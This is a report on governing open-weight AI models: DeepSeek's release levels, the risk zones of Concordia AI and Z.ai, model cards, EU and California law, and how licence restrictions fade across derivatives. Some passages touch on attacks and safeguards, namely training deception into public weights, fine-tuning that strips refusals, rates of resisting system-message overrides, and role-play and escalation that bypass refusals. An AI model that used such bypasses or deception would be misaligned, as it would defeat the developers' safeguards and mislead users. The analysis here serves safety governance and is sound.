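A red line is an outcome that the company regards as unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, evaluators judge how close the model could bring someone to that outcome. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) counts five red lines across the four risk areas. Evaluators consider where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what abilities would make the harm possible. They record how severe and how likely the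 harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and the marginal and cumulative contributions.

DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model able to deceive people but not inclined to differs from one that is inclined to. This distinction is useful for an online service but less reassuring when the weights are public, because a user who wants a deceptive model can train that inclination into it.

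DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It may instead pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The DeepSeek committee that approves L2 and L3 weights has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the members come from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate safety to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases.

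These arrangements give safety staff a formal chance to stop a release, but DeepSeek still judges its own models. Its committee includes people responsible for the product and relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. DeepSeek promises to state in each model card which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Outsiders might therefore be unable to check the most important reason for releasing an L3 model, which is that its safety margin is sufficient.

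It isn't clear whether DeepSeek still stands by the policy. On 4 December, a day after the document went up, 观察者网 noticed that it had disappeared from the company's website and reported no explanation. Later that day it described the contents from copies that users had saved. A ChinaTechNews article on 5 December treated the policy as in force and didn't mention the removal. DeepSeek may have dropped the rules or taken the document down to correct it. Until the company restores the document or explains the removal, the levels aren't a reliable guide to how it will handle its next release.

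### The levels applied to an invented model

Suppose a developer has a new model and follows DeepSeek's rule. All the scores below are fictional, and higher scores mean more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Frontier | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 58 | 75 | L2 |
| Biology and chemistry | 41 | 47 | 70 | L1 |

The model's cyber score is between 58 and 75, so it is at L2 for cyberattacks. Its biology score is below that of the best open model, so it is at L1 for biology. We assume it is also at L1 for manipulation and loss of control. The developer can't average these results or let the three at L1 outweigh the one at L2, so it needs a red-line analysis for cyberattacks, the protective measures, a test without filters and the committee's approval before it publishes the weights.

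The committee might ask that security firms get a month of access before it reviews the evidence again. It might also refuse. L2 only establishes that the model is ahead of what people can already download. Whether 62 is dangerous has to be established by the red-line analysis.

The level can change even if the model stays the same. If a rival publishes an open model that scores 64, the developer's new model drops to L1 for cyberattacks and no longer needs the extra steps. This makes sense as a judgement of marginal risk, since people could already download something stronger. But it means the least careful developer can lower the requirements for all the others.

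DeepSeek's rule handles small steps better. Each of the five releases that took the open level from 10 to 25 beat the previous best open model, so each would have been at L2 or higher. The developer would have had to compare every release with the red lines, however small the improvement.

A model's level can also depend on which test the developer uses. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model reasons about security flaws, and Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. If Mythos 5 represented the frontier, a developer relying on CyberGym would have to rate GLM-5.3 as L3. Epoch AI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber, which would make it L2. When assessments give different levels, a cautious developer would use the higher one, because a needless delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release.

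### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai published a rule that sorts models by how much risk remains after the developer has done what it can to reduce it, rather than first ranking them against other models, as DeepSeek's system does. Besides red lines, the rule includes yellow lines, which are early signs that a developer needs stronger precautions.

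They consider four things together:

- where and how people could run the model
- who could misuse it or cause an accident with it
- the most dangerous ability that a well-resourced user could get out of it
- how well society could withstand and recover from the harm

For a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software, the first three points determine how exposed hospitals are. The fourth depends on whether hospitals can fix flaws quickly and keep treating patients during an attack. A model crosses the threshold when the exposure is more than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask developers to make an overall judgement about this rather than pass or fail each point separately, and they don't give a formula for it.

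An ability that is acceptable in a closed model can be unacceptable in an open-weight one, because publishing the weights puts the model in more settings and lets more people change it. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
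| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and by model platforms | Restrict or stage access, for example through vetted researchers, approved users or an online service |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The green zone is demanding because it covers altered versions of a model as well as the original. Fine-tuning can remove most safeguards, so a developer can't get a dangerous model into the green zone by training it to refuse harmful requests. Either the model has to lack the dangerous ability, or society has to be able to cope with that ability.

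The yellow zone is hardest for open models. Identity checks, filters and monitoring may make a yellow-zone model acceptable to offer online, but they stop working once the weights are public. A developer can still give people access to such a model, but it has to keep some control over who gets access and how.

Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, although Z.ai helped write the framework and was judging its own conduct. Tse and colleagues don't publish the model's zone or the measurements that would place it in one. The example shows the order of the steps, but another developer couldn't use it to work out where the yellow zone ends.

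The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about a model that is weaker than the best open one but crosses a red line. DeepSeek would put it at L1 and could publish it after an ordinary assessment, while Tse and colleagues would suspend the release. DeepSeek's approach makes sense in that withholding the model may achieve little when people can download a stronger one. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody has to face the fact that open models have already become too dangerous. Developers would do better to compare every model with the red lines, and to treat the existence of stronger open models as one piece of evidence about how much a delay would help.

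### The dispute over the most capable models

This dispute is about whether to release general-purpose models that equal or surpass the best open ones in a dangerous skill, above all hacking. It does not concern most open models. Nobody proposes to hold back a speech recogniser for Māori, for example, or a model that diagnoses cassava disease.

The case for withholding such weights is that misuse could be widespread and a release can't be undone. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks without human guidance. If anyone could download such a model, attackers could use it on many unpatched systems at once. Publishing too early is therefore a worse mistake than waiting too long, which loses some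 months of benefit that the developer can partly make up later.

Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks. Researchers and organisations with confidential data lose the benefits of holding the weights. The delay may be pointless if another developer publishes something similar, as happened with GPT-2. The developer also decides alone which hospitals, governments or security firms deserve early access.

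The best-known case for openness is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026 with more than 250 signatories, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the research group EleutherAI. The signatories make the familiar arguments about cost, privacy, outside scrutiny and independence from a single supplier. They also argue that open weights lower prices by increasing competition in models, chips and online services.

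On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as good as those that attackers use. Closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and if a society relies on only a few of them, a problem with one could affect much of that society. The signatories concede that public weights carry risks, but they oppose a ban and want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

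Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that becomes more valuable when models are free, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Their argument about competition is still strong, but their argument about defence is less complete. Defenders need capable models, and a developer can give them access before it publishes the weights, as Z.ai did. Vetted access works well for a large security firm but does much less for a volunteer who maintains an important piece of software and has never heard of the programme. Public weights have a real advantage for such volunteers.

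Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a developer can respond to it, as an online provider can. But the developer of a public model would learn from an accident it could no longer undo. However, predictions of harm can also be wrong, as OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were, and a rule based only on what might go wrong could keep useful models closed for years.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The letter is addressed to policymakers and opposes legal restrictions. It doesn't oblige its signatories to publish anything, and Google and OpenAI signed it while keeping their strongest models closed. A developer could consistently oppose a legal ban and still withhold a particular model.

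观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models before publishing the weights. If this worked, users would get nearly all of a model's benefits with less danger. But defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers, so the companies would have to test how much the reduction hinders defenders and how long it lasts.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes that developers choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A developer might begin with monitored online access, then add fine-tuning on its own servers and access for vetted defenders, and publish the weights when the evidence allows. Each release should inform the next, and a model that is too risky to publish today may become safe to publish as defences improve. The company acknowledges that every expansion of access gives more people a chance to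 misuse a model, but defenders need to work with capable models to prepare. The stages therefore have to move quickly enough that defenders are not learning from an outdated model.

This rule is more useful than a general preference for open or closed models because it tells the developer what to do while it is uncertain. It also discourages indefinite delay by requiring the developer to open the model further when good evidence arrives. Its weakness is that Thinking Machines doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so someone who fears misuse can always ask for another test, while someone who wants to publish can call the existing tests sufficient. Developers could reduce such disputes by announcing, before each stage begins, how long it will last, which results would lead to wider access and which would prevent it.

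The company has so far published only models behind the frontier, so it has yet to apply the rule to a model clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download.

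## Documenting the model and its data

Another clinic can rerun the Swahili team's 100 requests only if it knows they exist and how the original model did on them. Most people who adapt an open model never speak to its developer, so they depend on what the developer wrote down. Developers usually put this information in a model card, a document published with the model that describes its uses, tests, limits and origin.

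### What a reader can decide from a card

A downstream developer, who builds on another developer's model, needs to know whether that model fits the task, what to retest and which safeguards to add. Suppose the clinic team had considered building on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. OpenAI states in the models' shared card that gpt-oss-20b needs at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The clinic's laptop has 8, so the team could have rejected the model without downloading it.

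A team with a better computer could next check the language scores. On an academic test translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss-20b scored 61% in Swahili at its most thorough reasoning setting and 46% at its quickest. The Spanish scores were 81% and 75%. Exam questions are not much like hurried clinic notes, but the lower Swahili scores are a good reason to test the model's Swahili first.

OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented facts and can use language that breaks the company's safety standards. App makers who read this know to filter or summarise the reasoning before users see it.

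### Where cards came from

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets" in 2018, borrowing the idea from the datasheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records what a dataset contains, why and how its creators collected it, how they cleaned it, and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed a similar document for models in 2019 and called it a model card. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a group for whom the model works badly.

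Hugging Face later built model cards into its platform, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Each card is a text file with a header that software can read. The standard template has sections for bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them empty. Some projects publish other documents, such as BigCode's governance card.

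### A useful card, field by field

**Purpose and excluded uses.** The model card should name the intended users and task, and the uses the developer did not test or does not support. OpenAI reports good results for gpt-oss on health questions but adds that it does not intend the models for diagnosing or treating disease. Without that statement, a reader could easily conclude from the scores that the models are suitable for medical use.

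The developer should document the exact version of the model it started from and every later change, including merging and compression. It should also name any model that wrote training examples or graded answers, because a new model can acquire another model's behavior without sharing its weights. If somebody later finds a fault in one of those earlier models, people who use or build on the new model can then tell whether to check it for the same fault.

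**Data sources and filtering.** A good entry on pretraining data gives the main sources and languages with rough shares, the licence or permission for each source, what each filter targeted, and how much of that material it missed in a checked sample. The gpt-oss model card covers pretraining data in three sentences. It says that OpenAI used trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material, and set a cutoff of June 2024. A reader can't tell from this how much of the text was in Swahili or how much the filters removed.

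**Safety training.** Developers should document which requests they trained the model to refuse and whether people or another model judged the answers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to put system messages (which a host can set) ahead of the app developer's instructions, and the app developer's ahead of the user's. In one set of tests where users tried to make the model override its system message, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time, compared with 92% for the closed o4-mini. App developers should therefore add a check outside the model instead of relying on a written instruction.

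**Test conditions and failures.** Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and right answers to 17%. The lack of web access matters because a product that lets the model look things up should do better, and one that doesn't will probably make up a lot of facts.

Developers should also break down averages by subject. In difficult, many-turn conversations, the same model avoided unsafe answers 97% of the time on sexual content involving minors, but only 69% on non-violent crime. With this breakdown, the maker of a shopping assistant can see where to add a filter.

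**Required settings.** OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format for marking who wrote each message, and says using it correctly is critical to getting the best results. One rule is to delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. A developer who doesn't know this rule could get worse answers and blame the model.

Each card should describe one identifiable set of files and include a date, a list of changes since the last version and an address for reporting faults. A small project should also say how often somebody checks that address.

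The fictional clinic team could fit all this on one page:

| Field | Entry in the invented card |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Five-line Swahili summaries for nurses taking over a shift |
| Excluded uses | Diagnosis, treatment advice, notes in other languages, insurers, courts |
| Ancestry | Name and exact version of the four-billion-weight base model; fine-tuned, then compressed to half a byte per weight |
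| Data | Real notes from the partner clinics, kept private; names removed before training; collection method described in a separate file |
| Safety training | Nurses wrote examples of refused requests for diagnosis and treatment |
| Results | Missed 4 of 300 allergies or pregnancies, and 5 of 300 in notes full of abbreviations; invented a finding in 1 of 300 summaries |
| Settings | Keep the code that copies medication lines; the model must not write doses |
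| Version and contact | Version 1.2; a volunteer reads fault reports every Monday |

### Turning a warning into something people can check

Many model cards include a warning like "This model may generate harmful content." That is true of almost every language model, so readers learn nothing about the particular model. Chae and colleagues call such warnings "non-operational" because the developer doesn't say what it tested, what went wrong or what makes the problem worse.

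The clinic team could write this instead:

> Version 1.2, compressed and run at default settings, refused all 100 direct requests for a diagnosis or treatment. It gave advice in 7 of the 100 when the writer posed as a teacher setting an exercise. After further training on 300 ordinary notes, it gave advice in 8 of the 100 direct requests. Two nurses judged the answers. The requests are in the test folder. The test included no requests in English.

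A second clinic can now repeat the test. If its copy gives advice in 20 of the 100 teacher requests instead of 7, the clinic should look for a difference in its files or settings, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred comparisons. The clinic also knows to repeat the direct requests after fine-tuning, and to write its own test if its nurses use English.

### What the cards on Hugging Face contain

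Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the cards for words linked to twelve kinds of risk, using categories from the US standards agency NIST, and also recorded licences and use policies.

Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 models (99.6%) had a card of some kind and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. The number of risk words in a model's documentation had no meaningful link to its downloads, which accounted for less than 1% of the variation (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many risk words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few.

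Keyword counts are a weak measure of documentation, and this list was loose. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counted towards chemical, biological and nuclear risk, and "capabilities" counted towards information security too. So a card that described a model's "coding capabilities" would count towards both of the study's most common categories without mentioning safety. A software "environment" counted as environmental impact, and "synthetic" training data as abusive content. The 75.2% figure appears to be based on the same list, in which case the share of cards with real safety information could be much lower.

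The list also favors vague warnings. A card whose only warning is that a model "may produce dangerous content" scores in two categories, while the clinic team's checkable paragraph scores zero because it contains none of the listed words. A developer may also score badly if it puts its detailed card in a separate document, as OpenAI did.

The lack of a link with popularity is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of model cards than it seems. The finding concerns the number of certain words, and all 500 models were popular, so the study can't show whether they have better cards than the many models that hardly anyone downloads. It does suggest that heavy use alone won't lead developers to write more about risk. The complaint about quality has better support in an analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues (2024), which Chae and colleagues cite. That analysis found notable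 gaps in how developers described limitations and evaluation.

### A safety card built around ancestry

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. Its longest questions are about the model's ancestry, which they call "heritage". The developer lists the base model and any merging or further pretraining, then every other model that influenced the result. That influence can come through synthetic examples, distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs), imitation of another model's preferences, or scores another model gave during training. The developer also says whether the influence affected skills, style, refusals or safety rules, and estimates the share of training data involved.

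If a developer fine-tunes an open model on 50,000 answers written by a closed model, the new model may refuse the same questions as the closed one, for reasons that only the closed model's maker knows. A downstream developer who sees odd refusals and has no record of which model wrote the answers could spend weeks looking for the cause in the wrong dataset.

The rest of the safety card covers the safety training methods, the model's observed behaviour and the gaps in testing. For harmful requests, the developer fills in separate results for direct requests, rewordings, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns and known tricks for getting round refusals, and states the size of the test and who judged it. A notice warns people who make derivatives that the results apply only to this release. They may link to the original card, but they must not copy it as if it described their own version.

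Chae and colleagues make scores on standard safety tests optional because they put a model's origin ahead of benchmarks. This looks like the wrong priority for someone about to use a model, since two derivatives of the same base model can behave very differently after a few hundred examples of fine-tuning, and only a test will reveal it. But outsiders who have the weights can run a missing test themselves, whereas they usually can't reconstruct a missing record of what went into training. A model's ancestry is also easy to record when the model is made and nearly impossible to recover two years later.

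Nobody yet knows whether the card would reduce harm. Chae and colleagues leave that to future studies comparing misuse across models with better and worse documentation. They also want platforms to pass a machine-readable record of each model's ancestry on to its derivatives, because safety information tends to get lost as people copy and rename models.

### What the law requires in December 2026

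The EU's AI Act sets documentation duties for general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act also covers developers outside Europe if they make the model available there, which includes uploading the weights to a public repository.

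Developers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the duties:

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
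| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The developer of an exempt model must still publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the data it trained on, but doesn't have to publish the data itself.

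Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer loses the exemption if the model's licence allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. A developer also loses it by charging for the model or by offering it only on the developer's own site with advertisements. The licence may include narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate.

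To qualify for the exemption, the developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations. In practice, an exempt developer still needs something close to a basic model card.

The exemption for open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A good model card helps readers estimate how close a model is to the threshold. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Assuming each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is 2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold. Computing that OpenAI used outside that run, for example to generate private training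 data, could also count.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Act's duties are in force. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to comply with other parts of the Act but did not change the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. For models that were on the European market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

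California sets a much higher threshold. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish reports on each model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations and protective measures, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Chae and colleagues concluded that the Act left out most open-weight models, because only a few closed models had reached the threshold.

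A separate California law covers far more developers. The preamble to the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* describes this existing law, which requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post documentation about their training data. The law applies to systems released since 2022 and to substantial modifications of them, and the preamble mentions no minimum size.

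The clinic team's fine-tuning uses too little computing power for the EU's guidelines to treat the team as the provider of a general-purpose model. The team writes a card because other nurses will rely on the summaries.

### Unread cards, misusers and tired volunteers

Sceptics doubt that anyone reads documentation. Chae and colleagues cite the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argued in 2011 that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are meant for technically skilled readers, not ordinary consumers. This is plausible, but they give no evidence of how many developers read the cards or change their plans because of them.

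A developer can rely less on people reading its documentation. The clinic team could have its fine-tuning script run the 100 requests automatically and display a warning if the model starts giving advice. It could also list the excluded uses at the top of the card, before the details. Even a card with very few readers can do some good, since one engineer at a host may configure a model for thousands of customers.

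A more serious worry is that documentation could help people misuse the model. In their template, Chae and colleagues ask developers to state the most effective way to bypass the safeguards and how much effort it takes. Honest users benefit from knowing that role-play weakens the refusals, and disclosing this gives attackers little help because someone with the weights could discover it in an afternoon. A working prompt or a fine-tuning recipe would save an attacker much more time. Developers can publish failure rates by type of attack and share the prompts and recipes only with vetted reviewers. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. It published the results of its worst-case tests and gave outside experts details of its datasets and methods privately.

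The same care applies to documenting data filtering. Attackers who want to restore filtered knowledge need good training text, and a full list of the removed documents would help them find it. Most readers need only the subject, the filtering method, the amount removed and the estimated number of documents the filter missed.

Small projects also have limited time. The proposed safety card has nine sections and well over a hundred boxes and blanks, including questions about AI feedback, web browsing and bypass rates that make little sense for a cassava classifier. A volunteer faced with the whole form may publish nothing. Someone who fine-tunes a model over a weekend can link to the original card and add five lines: the base model's exact version, the data added, the intended use, the tests run with their results, and a contact. If they ran no safety tests, writing "not tested" is more useful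 than a general warning, because the next person then knows that the original model's results may no longer hold.

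## Licences and use policies

The clinic team's model card excludes use by insurers and courts, but an insurer that ignores the card breaks no rule. To forbid a use, a developer has to prohibit it in the licence, the legal document that gives others permission to copy, change and share the model. Many developers also publish a use policy, which lists permitted and prohibited uses. Whether the policy is binding depends largely on how the licence refers to it.

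### Three kinds of licence

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 come from ordinary software. They let people use, change and sell a work for any purpose, as long as anyone who passes it on includes the licence text and copyright notice. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, so a government can run the model on isolated, classified machines with "no usage policy to negotiate", as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out.

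Some companies write custom community licences for their own models, which allow most commercial use but include a use policy and other conditions. Meta requires people who build a new model on Llama 3.1 to start its name with "Llama". Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement (quoted in Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*).

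Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, forbid specified uses and require every derivative to carry the same prohibitions. Any developer can adopt one. BLOOM, StarCoder and the image generator Stable Diffusion were released under RAILs. In 2024, RAILs were the most common licences that restrict how a model may be used, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024).

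The prohibitions can cover more than a developer might expect. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) cites a RAIL that bars using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". The clinic team would need a lawyer's opinion before building on a model licensed under that clause, because summarising a patient's test results comes close to interpreting them.

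### One surveillance tool under three licences

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model to guess people's religion and health from their social media posts. It sells this derivative model to landlords, who use it to screen tenants without asking them.

| Licence on the original model | Does it allow this use? | What the company must give the landlords |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Yes | The licence text and notices |
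| Community licence with Meta's Llama 2 policy and Gemma's rule on passing on terms | No, if the law requires the tenants' consent | A copy of the agreement |
| RAIL that names surveillance | No | The same prohibition, as a term of the derivative's own licence |

The permissive licence gives the original developer no grounds to object, although the tenants may have a claim under privacy law. Meta's policy forbids people to "infer health, demographic, or other sensitive personal or private information" unless they have the rights and consents the law requires. A government that had legalised this kind of monitoring could therefore do it without breaching the clause.

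A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) can forbid the use of a model for surveillance even where local law allows it. RAILs differ, so a developer who wants to forbid surveillance has to check that the licence they choose does so.

### Why use limits conflict with open source

The Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour, so RAIL licences, including BLOOM's, and Llama licences do not meet its criteria. RAILs also conflict in practice with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derivatives to stay under the same terms. Chae and colleagues note that copyleft licences don't allow anyone to add further restrictions, but a RAIL requires people to add them.

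Some developers release a model under a permissive licence and try to limit its use through a separately published policy. Most of Alibaba's popular Qwen models, for example, have an Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba's usage policy is on its website, but neither the licences nor the model cards mention it.

A separate use policy probably doesn't bind someone who received the model under Apache 2.0. The licence already gives that person broad rights, and its conditions for passing the model on don't limit use. An open-source licence also takes effect without the recipient's agreement because it only grants permission, whereas a use policy restricts what the recipient may do and so normally needs their consent. Courts differ between countries, but American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website links to without giving visitors proper notice.

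In their sample of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, Chae and colleagues found that 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). Only 106 models (21.2%) had a use policy. For 89 of these, the policy was part of a custom licence, and the other 17 were Gemma models with a separate policy. Another 75 models had no explicit licence.

The 21.2% figure excludes Qwen's 96 models because their cards don't mention the policy. Including them would raise the share to about 40%, but the added policies would be among the least likely to bind anyone.

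Developers have moved both towards and away from use restrictions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences without use restrictions were losing share of downloads, mainly to licences with use policies. But DeepSeek attached restrictions to some of its earlier models and later switched to the MIT licence.

### How notices disappear

Even permissive licences have conditions, and hardly anyone in AI meets them. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues started with 1.9 million models listed on Hugging Face in August 2025. They traced the models back to the datasets their makers had declared and forward to the GitHub applications whose code loaded them. After dropping projects with no likes, they had 124,278 complete chains from dataset to model to application. In 28,724 chains, the dataset, model and application all had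 a permissive label.

The team then scanned the files in those chains for the full licence text and a copyright notice.

| Permissively labelled item | Number checked | Full licence text | Both text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers had both. Jewitt and colleagues blame the design of the platforms. GitHub users expect a licence file among a project's files, but on Hugging Face a developer usually only picks a licence label for the model card.

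When a model came with both, only 121 of 2,104 linked applications (5.75%) reproduced its copyright notice. The team searched for the notice's exact wording, ignoring only differences in punctuation and capitalisation, so it would have missed credit that was worded differently. An application that downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs, instead of including a copy, may also have no duty to reproduce the notice.

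This audit covers only permissive licences, so the missing terms are credits and legal text, which take a minute to copy. People would probably be even less careful with a page of prohibitions.

### How prohibitions disappear

An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), did include licences with use restrictions. It compared the licences of models and applications across 362,424 links. By its assessment, 35.5% of the applications conflicted with the model's terms. In most of these cases, a developer had used a model with an AI-specific licence in an application with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the repositories using models with AI-specific licences kept that type of licence.

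The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Using the European Commission's table of compatible licences gave 3.2%, because the table doesn't cover AI-specific terms. The higher figure probably overstates actual breaches, since programmers can put their own code under MIT while leaving the model under its original licence. But someone who sees only the application's MIT label won't learn that the model inside it has prohibited uses.

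In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced restrictions from original models to their derivatives. They collected the public records of 2.14 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and worked out which models came from which. They identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and 133,812 derivatives within ten steps of them, where each step is a fine-tuning, merger, compression or similar change. A program searched the licence texts for prohibitions. On 200 texts that the team had labelled with human review, 96% of the texts the program flagged contained restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the texts that contained them.

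Visible restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps of derivation, so roughly 59% of derivatives still show the restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Restrictions stay in public view only if the maker of each derivative writes them down again, whereas abilities are passed on through the weights.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public record was enough to determine which restrictions applied to each derivative. They define the "governance horizon" as the point at which this is possible for no more than 20% of models, and they found it at seven steps. That figure makes the situation sound better than it is, because the record was enough for only 38% of derivatives after a single step. With a limit of 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would have been one step.

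Merging models causes some of the loss. When people merged only restricted models, 4.5% put the result under a permissive licence, compared with 6.6% when they merged restricted models with unrestricted ones. The difference is small, and missing information is a much bigger problem than people openly replacing strict terms with loose ones.

Laufer and colleagues report a milder result. The parent and child models had the same licence in about 85% of the 320,065 pairs they examined, although most changes were towards looser terms. The two results are compatible because most licences on Hugging Face are permissive and have no prohibitions to remove, whereas Xu and colleagues began only with restricted models and treated a missing licence as missing evidence.

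Ordinary software keeps its licence information better. Xu and colleagues studied Python packages that depend on GPL code. On a scale where the GPL scores 1 and a permissive licence scores 0, the average fell to 0.42 after two steps along the chain of dependencies, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth. Python packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, so anyone can trace the terms back to their source. The comparison is only rough, because the score measures how strict the licences are rather than whether one prohibition survives.

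A platform could require a licence declaration for every model. In the team's simulation, applying this rule to half of the models without a licence extended the horizon from seven steps to 8.5 on average, and applying it to three quarters extended it to almost 20. Automatically copying the parent's licence to half of them made almost no difference, because many chains have no declared licence to copy. The declaration rule, as simulated, treated models in those chains as restricted by default, which would complete the records but make some entries wrong.

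Xu and colleagues measured what the public can see, not what the law requires. A restriction may still apply to a derivative whose card omits it, so the landlords in the example could be breaking terms they have never read.

### Whether a developer could enforce the terms

A licence is normally enforceable because copying the work without permission would infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights in the United States. American copyright law requires a human author, and nobody chooses the billions of numbers that training produces. The law also doesn't protect purely functional material. Developers can't easily claim the weights as a database either, since they rarely own the data they train on and American law has no separate right in databases. The software that runs a model is probably protected, but users can switch to other software.

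No settled precedent has resolved whether copyright protects model weights. One argument for protection is that courts protect compiled software, which also consists of numbers no person typed. Henderson and Lemley reply that a programmer wrote the original code from which a machine produced those numbers, while nobody writes weights in that way.

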